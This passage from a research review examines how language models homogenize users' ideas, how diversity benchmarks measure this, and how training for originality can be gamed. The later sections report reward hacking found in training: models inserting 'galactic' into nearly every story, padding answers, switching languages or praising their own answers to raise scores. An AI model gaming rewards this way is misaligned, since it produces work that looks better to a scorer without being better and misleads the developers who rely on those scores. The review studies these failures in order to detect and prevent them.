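The researchers counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, a story with the same plot but new character names is not a new answer. They compared 1,100 pairs of answers themselves and used 1,000 of these judgments to train a classifier, which then sorted the models' answers into groups. The classifier's judgments matched theirs on 79% of the 100 pairs they had held back.

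The errors matter because the classifier compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group. If it wrongly matched different answers 20% of the time, and these errors were independent, a new answer that differed from all five existing groups would still have a 67% chance of being placed in one of them. The benchmark may therefore understate variety in the models whose answers vary most.

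GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers in ten tries on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only 1.76. Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74, but many of its answers were poor. To take quality into account, Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks for another answer with probability $p = 0.8$ each time and gains nothing from a repeat. A model's utility score is then

$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{i-1} v_i$$

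where $v_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if it repeats an earlier answer. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and one that gave ten different perfect answers would score 10. GPT-4o scored 3.27, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36. The best score, 4.63, went to another small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also compared answers across models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, then chose 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock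 Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

They also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number is hard to interpret without a comparison. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinct answers and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so eight is not close to either.

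Newer models don't seem to repeat themselves less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 of them for metaphors on 12 topics, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was 0.805. The requests differed from the original ones, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

The way these benchmarks judge quality is also a problem. NoveltyBench's quality scores come from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models and LLM judges agreed with people less when the answers were of similar quality. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations tend to shrink when there is less variation to explain. But a test of variety has to recognize when different answers are about equally good, and those are the cases where these programs agree with people less.

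A larger problem is the lack of an adequate human baseline. Models often compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Zhang and colleagues wrote eight answers of their own to each of 100 requests, and these were more varied than most models' answers, but eight colleagues at one university are a small and rather uniform sample. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

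### Comparing a model with unaided people

Azad and Baten's test includes the missing baseline. They define crowding as the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two outputs drawn at random from the same source. If $\kappa_H$ is the crowding of ideas that people produce without AI and $\kappa_A$ is the crowding of a model's ideas on the same task, then the excess crowding is

$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \kappa_A - \kappa_H)$$

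and the model's diversity relative to people's is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

A $\rho$ of 0.5 means that the model's ideas are half as varied as people's. As long as people don't all give identical answers, a model has no excess crowding exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1. In that case $1-\kappa_H$ is positive, so $\rho \ge 1$ is equivalent to $1-\kappa_A \ge 1-\kappa_H$, or $\kappa_A \le \kappa_H$, which is the condition for $\Delta$ to be zero.

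Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, unusual uses for objects, and slogans for an imaginary smartphone. All nine combinations of model and task had a $\rho$ below 1. GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 0.179, on slogans, where its $\Delta$ was 0.331.

We can work out the two crowding levels from these figures. The definitions imply that $\Delta = (1-\rho)(1-\kappa_H)$ when $\rho$ is below 1, so $1-\kappa_H$ is 0.331 divided by 0.821, or 0.403. Crowding is therefore about 0.597 for people and 0.928 for GPT-5.4, almost the same as the researchers' direct estimates of 0.596 and 0.926. They calculate crowding as $(1 + \text{cosine})/2$, so the average cosine similarity is about 0.19 between two people's slogans and about 0.86 between two of GPT-5.4's.

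The comparison is not quite even, because the 95 people had three minutes to write at least three slogans and as many more as they could, while each request to a model asked for exactly one. The researchers then drew one slogan at random from each person's list, which might be that person's fifth idea and less obvious than the first. Comparing the models with people's first slogans would be fairer. The difference in instructions is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-5.4's, but it could determine whether a model with a $\rho$ close to 1 passes.

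The test takes little work to run on a new model once the human baseline exists. Fifty outputs per task were enough, since increasing the number from 40 to 50 changed the models' crowding estimates by at most about 0.1%. But a developer needs a new human baseline for each kind of task, and clean human data is getting harder to collect.

### How much does sharing a model cost?

Excess crowding matters more when more people use the same model. Azad and Baten estimate the cost to one user as

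$$C = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

where $X$ is the number of other people using the model for the same task and $\gamma$ is the value of having a distinctive idea. The table gives the cost for slogans as a share of $\gamma$.

| Other users | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 12% |
| 5 | 81% | 48% |
| 10 | 96% | 73% |
| 25 | 100% | 96% |

In this model, using AI makes sense only if the benefit is greater than the loss. When someone wants ideas for tonight's dinner, $\gamma$ is close to zero, so the loss is too. But an advertising agency with ten competitors using GPT-5.4 would lose nearly all the value of a distinctive slogan.

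These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the researchers had measured crowding by cosine similarity itself, counting negative values as zero, $\Delta$ would have been roughly twice as large. The loss from sharing GPT-5.4 with one other person would then have been about 48% instead of 28%, for the same slogans. The ratio $\rho$ would have stayed about the same, so it is the more reliable of the two measures.

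The formula also treats each additional user as an independent risk of overlap, but overlaps are concentrated on the most popular ideas. Suppose people never repeat each other's slogans, and a model gives 30% of its users the same slogan and everyone else a unique one. Two users then match with a probability of 0.09. With 25 other users, the formula gives a user an 89% chance of at least one match. The true figure is 30%, because only users who received the popular slogan can have a match.

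For the same reason, the formula exaggerates small differences when $\rho$ is near 1. A model with a $\rho$ of 0.99 on slogans would have a $\Delta$ of only 0.004, but its estimated loss would rise to 98% with 1,000 other users, compared with zero for a model with a $\rho$ of 1. No test with 50 outputs can tell these two models apart. For GPT-5.4 on slogans, the 95% confidence interval for $\rho$ ran from 0.096 to 0.275.

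### Changing the prompt or the measure

A model's score can change greatly with the prompt. Azad and Baten combined high and low levels of five personality traits into 32 personas and had the models answer as each one. The table gives $\rho$ with a neutral prompt, then with the personas.

| Model | Slogans | Stories | Unusual uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.179, 0.927 | 0.372, 0.616 | 0.526, 0.507 |
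| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.673, 0.960 | 0.486, 0.699 | 0.309, 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.660, 0.926 | 0.446, 0.724 | 0.645, 0.766 |

Personas helped in eight of the nine cases, and with them all three models wrote slogans that were nearly as diverse as people's. By the formula above, GPT-5.4's figure with ten other users would fall from 96% to about 26%. Raising the temperature also helped, though usually much less. A developer could assign personas without asking users to do anything.

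However, these scores come from embeddings, which also respond to style, and a cheerful persona may phrase the same slogan differently from an anxious one. Schaeffer and colleagues found signs of this when they told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the embeddings' spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, while the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, so it is hard to say how much of the new variety was in the ideas.

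The choice of similarity measure can affect scores as much as the prompt does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as noted above, scored very differently by embeddings and by concept groups. When Azad and Baten reduced each story to a one-sentence plot summary, GPT-5.4's $\rho$ on stories rose from 0.372 to 0.509. Its $\rho$ on slogans rose from 0.179 to 0.368 when they measured similarity by counting shared words.

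Every model still fell short of human diversity by every measure, and the three models ranked in the same order across measures on stories and unusual uses. The test therefore seems better for comparing models than for certifying them. For example, if a regulator or company required a $\rho$ of at least 0.7, Claude would fail on unusual uses when diversity is measured with embeddings but pass when it is measured with concept groups.

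### What users do with the answers

A model's outputs show how similar people's ideas would be if each person submitted one of its answers unchanged. Azad and Baten acknowledge that users choose among suggestions and edit them, and that expertise and interface design also matter, but their experiments did not include any of these factors.

Excess crowding depends on how many users submit the model's answers. Suppose a share $a$ of users do so, while the rest use the model but submit their own ideas. The probability that two randomly chosen users both submit the model's answers is $a^2$. If people's own ideas are no more similar to the model's than to each other, the excess crowding is $a^2\Delta$. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it would fall from 0.331 if all users submitted the model's answers to 0.083 if half did and 0.030 if 30% did. The estimated loss with ten other users would fall from 96%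 to 56% and 26%, respectively.

The true figures could be higher, because the model's slogans may be close to what people typically write. In that case, each copied slogan would also resemble many of the slogans people wrote themselves. The researchers could check this by comparing people's slogans with the model's in the data they already have. Editing would probably lower the figures. Dong and Yakura found that even people who received AI ideas wrote more varied metaphors than models simulating those people did.

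Users' requests aren't independent of each other either. Most of Anderson and colleagues' participants began by pasting in the task, which is close to what the test assumes, but their later requests could lead them in different directions. In a company, employees may share a prompt that worked well, and a suggestion that one of them likes can spread to the others without anyone asking the chatbot again. The test could therefore overestimate crowding among strangers and underestimate it within a team.

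The experiments by Padmakumar and He and by Wan and Kalman suggest that the variety in a model's output affects its users, which fits the theory behind $\rho$. But neither tested whether a model's score predicts the size of its effect on users.

### Testing how a chatbot treats its users

A chatbot can also affect people's thinking by doing too much of it for them. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether an assistant supports a user's control over her own life, for example by leaving important decisions to her and encouraging her to learn. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), combines material from HumanAgencyBench and 25 other benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing one behavior.

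Of these metrics, 460 describe desirable behaviors and 349 describe harmful ones. A model passes by showing the desirable behavior or avoiding the harmful one. The researchers had a language model write three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran every version with each of ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and often pressed the model being tested to fail, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behavior had occurred.

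| Area | Desirable behavior shown | Harmful behavior avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| Cognition and judgment | 71.0% | 51.0% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

In creative tasks, models did well at showing desirable behavior but scored low on avoiding harm. The low score means little because it comes from only three metrics. On the metrics from HumanAgencyBench, models showed the desirable behavior 72.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behavior 45.8% of the time.

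However, the high creativity score doesn't measure homogenization. A model can pass by suggesting alternatives, broadening the user's perspective and refining her ideas without changing what she wants to do. The judge reads one conversation at a time, so a chatbot that suggested a miniature planter to every user could pass every time. To detect this, researchers would have to run the same scenario with many different users and compare the ideas they ended up with. They could start with simulated users, but the results would depend on how varied those users were.

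The learning results are more informative about thinking. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for her own ideas, but when she pressed, it wrote the thesis, the outline and the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations, so it followed one rule of academic honesty while doing nearly all of the student's thinking.

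Even so, getting less practice is different from coming to think alike. What counts as good help is also unclear. On a metric about helping learners in steps, pairs of expert reviewers choosing between pass, borderline and fail agreed only 44.4% of the time. The automated judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the researchers checked, but that is less reassuring given how often the experts disagreed.

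Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that their scores measure a model's behavior as a stand-in for its effects, so a model that passes a metric on supporting independence hasn't been shown to make anyone more independent. Because the simulated users put pressure on the models, the failure rates aren't estimates of how often these failures happen in ordinary use. Six-turn conversations are also too short to show whether a skill erodes over months. The researchers tested the models without the instructions, memory and safeguards of finished products, and the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

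All ten models failed every conversation that tested whether they would avoid intruding on a user's planning. This result seems too extreme to accept without further checks, and the researchers say they need to audit the scoring before blaming the models.

### A trial to check the predictions

To find out whether these scores predict effects on people, researchers would have to give people systems with different scores and compare the ideas those people produce. Ideally, the systems would be versions of one model, because they would be about equally capable and differences in capability couldn't explain the results. For example, the developer could use a single neutral prompt in one version, and two, eight or 32 personas in the others.

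Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would measure $\rho$ for each version and publish a predicted ranking of the versions by how much they would narrow people's ideas. A useless score would get the order right by chance half the time with two versions, but only one time in 24 with four.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of the four versions or to a group without AI. A sixth group could read a shared set of human ideas instead of using AI. Everyone would do the same creative tasks under supervision, so that nobody could use another chatbot. The researchers would save the AI's suggestions and the final ideas to see how many suggestions people took and how much they edited them. Raters would also have to score the quality of the ideas, since a version that kept ideas varied by giving bad advice would be no improvement.

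To test for changes in thinking, researchers would need to have participants use their assigned system for several weeks and do tasks without AI before the trial, right after it and a month later. They should compare the ideas from those tasks by concept group as well as by embedding.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

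$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For the two meta-analytic estimates of homogenization, 0.334 and 0.86, that is about 141 and 21 people per group. The larger number is the safer choice for comparing a version of the AI with no AI.

Comparing two versions of the AI takes many more people. If the best version caused half as much homogenization as the worst, the difference between them would be 0.167, and each group would need about 563 people. If a fifth of the participants missed the follow-up, each group would need to start with about 700. Testing for a steady trend across all four versions would require fewer people, but the experiment would still be larger than any so far on AI and story writing.

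These numbers are rough, partly because the formula assumes that each person contributes an independent score. Similarities within a pool are not independent, because the same idea is used in many pairs. In a group of 141 people, each person's idea appears in 140 of the 9,870 pairs. The same problem affected Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of Indian and American writing.

The earlier model of similarity, $s_{ij} = m + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$, shows how misleading it would be to treat the pairs as separate observations. The true variance of a pool's average similarity is

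$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose each text's typicality accounts for 10% of the variance between pairs, so that the two texts in a pair together account for 20%. With 141 people, the true standard error is then about 5.4 times the one a researcher would get by treating all 9,870 pairs as independent, so a difference that looked overwhelming could easily be due to chance.

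The researchers can avoid this by shuffling people instead of pairs. They would randomly reassign participants to the groups thousands of times, recalculate each group's average similarity each time, and count how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one. All of an idea's similarity scores would move with the person who wrote it, so the test would account for the overlap between pairs.

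Researchers could also get a preliminary answer without recruiting anyone, by calculating $\rho$ for the models used in past experiments and checking whether those with lower scores caused more homogenization. The calculation would use the same tasks and the ideas that participants wrote without AI. This would work only for models that are still available, and the experiments differ in many other ways, but it would show whether a large trial is worth the expense.

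## What happens when originality becomes a training objective?

A good test of variety could stop working if a developer trains a model to score well on it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Here, the program was a reward model fitted to people's choices between stories. The scores it gave kept rising, but the story-writing model's results on EQ-Bench, a separate writing benchmark, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

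The reward model may have scored ordinary stories well, but training favors whatever scores highest, including rare cases that a test would miss. Suppose one story in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a high score without making the story better. A test of 50 stories has a 0.5% chance of including one. Baldo and colleagues' training produced 512 stories at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in all, so the trick would appear about ten times by chance, and training would make it more common each time.

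### The cheapest way to raise each score

A developer could reward semantic distance, ratings of creativity, or diversity across a model's answers. Each score can rise without any gain in creativity.

| Reward | Cheapest way to raise it | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | Use rare or unrelated words | Predicted |
| Ratings by people or LLMs | Write more, praise the answer, sound literary | Partly observed |
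| Diversity across answers | Vary the wording or language, add padding | Observed for a word-based measure |

A greedy algorithm outscores language models at naming unrelated nouns, which shows that semantic distance can be maximized without creativity. A model trained on the same score would probably learn to do something similar. Rewarding rare word sequences would also mostly reward uncreative writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers judged expressions from human and AI texts. They found expressions with rarer word sequences creative more often, but still considered about 91% of the rarest quarter uncreative.

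Models have learned to exploit flaws in ratings during training. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that reward models for creative writing tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers that end with an explanation or praise of the answer itself. Compared with a model trained with the paper's own method, a model trained on such scores wrote 45% longer answers and about seven times as much self-explanation.

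A rich vocabulary can sway human raters, as the admissions essays suggested, and even near-nonsense can sway LLM judges. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University. He asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate variations on a plain text about a man walking in the rain. The models gave high marks to phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig didn't train a model on these ratings, so it is only a prediction that doing so would produce nonsense. *CreativeGame* (2026), which describes a system for generating video games, similarly predicts that rewarding an LLM's judgment would lead to games that "sound creative" but play like existing ones.

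While developing DARLING, a method of training for variety, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model could game diversity rewards. In one experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, they rewarded a model for using four-word sequences that didn't appear in its other answers to the same math problem. The model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

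DARLING itself compares meanings, which removes the simplest tricks but perhaps not all of them. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the name of one shop for a leather wallet and says she doesn't need to hear the model's whole thought process. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version gave more varied answers (Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy), but it added a long justification every time. Longer answers give a program more differences to find. The paper doesn't show how a model trained only for quality answered this request, so the padding may have come from the quality reward instead.

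### Why ordinary training narrows a model's answers

Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people seem to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, which has had no such training, considered it more probable. The researchers describe the reward for an answer $y$ as

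$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Preference training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

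$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and its exponent. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, which makes the exponent 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The chance that two users hear the same joke rises from 30% to 49%.

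A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the bias is in the ratings it learns from. However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for better writing. The estimates of $\alpha$ also use the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not reliably predict how much variety a model will lose.

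Training can also make it harder for users to get an answer other than the usual one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of disagreements about values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched that side. Training them to identify the matching answers restored much of this ability.

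The training was deliberately one-sided and concerned values, so it doesn't show that chatbots lose the ability to write unusual stories. But it is a reason to test what users get when they ask for something different, as well as what they get by default.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Preference training isn't always the main cause of lost diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers also released versions from intermediate stages of training. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

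| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million answers, all written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after this imitation stage, regained some variety by training on a broader set of examples, then lost much of it in preference training. The broader examples therefore changed when the loss occurred, but the two versions ended up almost equally narrow.

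*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liu in which imitation preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. If a few thousand examples can have this effect, removing or varying them may be simpler than designing a new reward.

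On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their measure, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety on this task but wrote no better than the base model.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, 57 to 64% on math, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A developer who tried to restore all the base model's diversity would also bring back many of its errors. Stories can't be checked this simply, because a dull plot isn't exactly wrong.

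### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but a typical set includes different jokes. On creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

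The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well. In a test with up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 94% of the possible answers with a simple request and 92% with verbalized sampling. For Llama 8B, the figures were 97% and 98%.

A varied list also doesn't guarantee variety among users. If everyone receives the same five jokes and picks one at random, two people will choose the same joke 20% of the time, compared with 100% if everyone receives the same single joke. But if most people take the first joke on the list, much of that benefit disappears.

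### Giving creative examples more weight

Preference training can also use examples that people have rated for creativity. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, started from a standard method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They then gave more weight to pairs whose preferred answer scored high on creativity:

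$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma)\,\ell\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the pair's usual contribution to training. Diversity, $\delta$, is the answer's average distance from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty, $\nu$, is how far apart the answer's words are in meaning, compared with what is typical for the prompt. Surprise, $\xi$, is how improbable the answer is under another language model, and $\gamma$ is a reward model's score for the answer's quality. The $\lambda$ terms set the balance between them.

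This design makes some gaming harder because the scores apply to answers that people wrote, so the model never earns a reward for its own tricks. Some of the measures are still odd. Novelty, for example, is an absolute difference, so an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning can also count as novel.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 42,058 English pairs from a dataset of over 200,000 human responses to more than 30 creativity tests. The version trained for each aspect of creativity scored highest on that aspect, but the researchers measured novelty, diversity and surprise with the same formulas they had used in training. Adding the quality score improved the answers but reduced the aspect the researchers were trying to increase.

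The models also gave more varied answers than existing models on NoveltyBench, which is a better test because it was not part of the training. In a separate evaluation, people made 320 comparisons without knowing the texts were AI-generated. They generally found the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than the alternatives. But the evaluation used only four prompts and compared five trained versions with four others. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pairing had 16 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

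Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that the models were more likely to write toxic or unsafe text, even when nobody had asked for it. This may be partly because their dataset includes answers to tests of "malevolent creativity".

### Rewarding answers that differ

In DARLING, the model writes eight answers to a request, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that fall outside its group. Its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity, so even an excellent answer gets no reward if it means the same as all the others.

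Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 requests from real users, once for quality alone and once with DARLING.

| Version | Different answers in ten tries | Win rate for general answers | Creative writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

Quality training removed more than half of the model's variety, while DARLING kept variety at about the original level and improved the answers further. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, variety rose from 2.95 to 4.26. LLM judges scored both quality columns, GPT-4o for the general answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the creative writing, so the quality gains may partly reflect those models' biases. The variety scores come from NoveltyBench, whose classifier was trained on the same human judgments as DARLING's, so the benchmark won't reveal mistakes that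 both classifiers make.

The math results avoid these problems because a program can check the answers. DARLING raised the share of correct answers on a single try by 3.5 percentage points for a small model and 1.9 for a larger one, compared with training for quality alone. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 tries rose by 7.6 points for the small model and 10.2 for the larger one. Rewarding variety seems to have helped the models explore more ways to solve a problem.

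Comparing only eight answers is a serious limitation when the concern is homogenization. Suppose a model has $k$ stock answers and gives each equally often. Any two answers then differ with probability $1 - 1/k$, so a model with 20 stock answers already gets 95% of the possible diversity score. Learning more answers would add little to its score. Yet if 1,000 people used the model, each would share an answer with about 50 others.

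### Learning from a word game

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid subjective ratings by training models on Codenames. In this game, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead teammates to some words on a board but not others. For instance, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

In a simplified version, the model practiced both giving clues and guessing. When it gave a clue, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the guesses $G$. With target words $T$ and other words $N$, the reward was

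$$\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

The last term penalizes guesses that aren't on the board. If there are four target words and four others, and Gemini picks three targets and one other word, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

After training on 3,680 examples, the largest of three Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, improved on 8 of 10 creativity benchmarks and on 20 of the 23 measures within them. Most gains were small. Its creative writing score on EQ-Bench, for example, rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. Its reasoning became slightly worse overall. The largest drop was on 30 competition math problems, of which it solved 20 instead of 24.

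The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters mostly improved at reasoning. Deshpande and colleagues say this made them less creative, but the results are more mixed, since the two models still improved on 14 and 12 of the 23 creativity measures. The clearest loss was in the Divergent Association Task, where each model wrote 100 lists of ten words. The number of different words fell from about 200 to 100 for the smallest model and from about 160 to 105 for the middle one. It rose from about 260 to 285 for the largest model, which is still low for 1,000 answers.

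Claude Opus 4.7 scored the stories, the uses for objects, the solutions to practical problems and the explanations of cartoon captions. Most of the other tasks, including understanding metaphors and matching captions to cartoons, have reference answers. Gains on tasks with reference answers don't depend on a judge's taste, but they are weak evidence about originality.

The reward doesn't favor originality much either. A clue works only if Gemini makes the same association, so the safest strategy is to choose associations that language models share. A model could also give the same clue every time it saw the same board without losing any reward. Nobody has shown that the models did this, but it could limit what the game teaches. The experiment had no comparison model trained similarly on a different task, so the gains may not come from word association.

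### Do the users' ideas become more varied?

None of these experiments on training for creativity examined what people do with the models' answers. More varied suggestions probably lead to more varied work, but whether that work reflects more varied thinking remains untested. A model could become so inventive that its users submitted more varied ideas while thinking less themselves.

Li and colleagues' quality-only and DARLING versions of the same model would suit a trial with users because they differ mainly in the diversity reward. The DARLING version also scores higher on quality, so researchers would have to check whether people accepted its suggestions more often.

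### Defenses against gaming

Several measures are harder to game than one if they fail in different ways. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) separates quality, diversity among a model's answers, and novelty compared with a reference set, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The measures should also compare answers both within and across prompts. DARLING compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a model could put "galactic" into every story it writes and still get full marks for diversity if the plots differed. Comparing stories across prompts would reveal the repetition.

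A minimum standard for quality can keep a model from earning rewards for nonsense, but it has to be stricter than the relevance requirement of Nakajima and colleagues, which every model met. *CreativeGame*, for example, halves the reward if a game fails to run. This works well when a program can check quality, but for stories the check is usually another reward model or LLM judge, which the model being trained can also learn to exploit.

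A fresh human baseline keeps the standard for originality up to date and provides a sensible stopping point. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more or less varied than the human answers they should match. A developer could therefore reward a model for matching the human range and give no credit for going beyond it, which would remove the incentive to keep adding strangeness. Dierking and colleagues tested a similar idea for opinions, training a model to express different views in chosen proportions while still improving on another reward. But matching the amount of human variety isn't enough if the model varies only its wording.

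Tasks and judges kept out of training can reveal gaming, as EQ-Bench did for the "galactic" stories. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to get higher scores from a small LLM judge through long answers and needless repetition. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training, but they still had some effect. Judges trained on similar data may also share weaknesses.

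Developers can also correct problems as they appear. In Baldo and colleagues' method, another model checks for suspicious habits every five training steps and adds penalties for them. The story-writing model finished with a score of 60.5 on EQ-Bench with these penalties, compared with 54.8 without them. Repairing the reward model was less successful. For a model trained as a counselor, the researchers added about 15,000 examples targeting the tricks they had found and trained again. The new model still learned to game the score, mostly with different tricks.

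The safest use of a diversity measure is therefore to audit models without training on it. Even this involves some optimization if developers use the audit to choose which version to release. If a developer tests 20 versions and half of the variation in their scores is random error, about half of the top version's apparent lead will be luck, on average. Retesting that version on new tasks would correct for this, and is far easier than undoing a trick the model has learned over thousands of training answers. The final audit should include people working with the model and then without it, because a model can't improve their unaided ideas just by learning what scores well with a judge.

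## Is it paternalistic to steer people toward originality?

A developer who learns from an audit that a model narrows its users' ideas could, for example, have the model suggest less common ideas or ask users for their own ideas first. Critics may call such steering paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good without their agreement.

By this definition, whether steering is paternalistic depends on the developer's reasons. Suppose a chatbot steers Ana away from the miniature planter. This is paternalistic if the developer's reason is that inventing things is good for her, but not if the reason is that Ben and Dev already have planters, because then the aim is to protect other people. And if Ana had asked for something nobody else would think of, the chatbot would only be doing as she asked.

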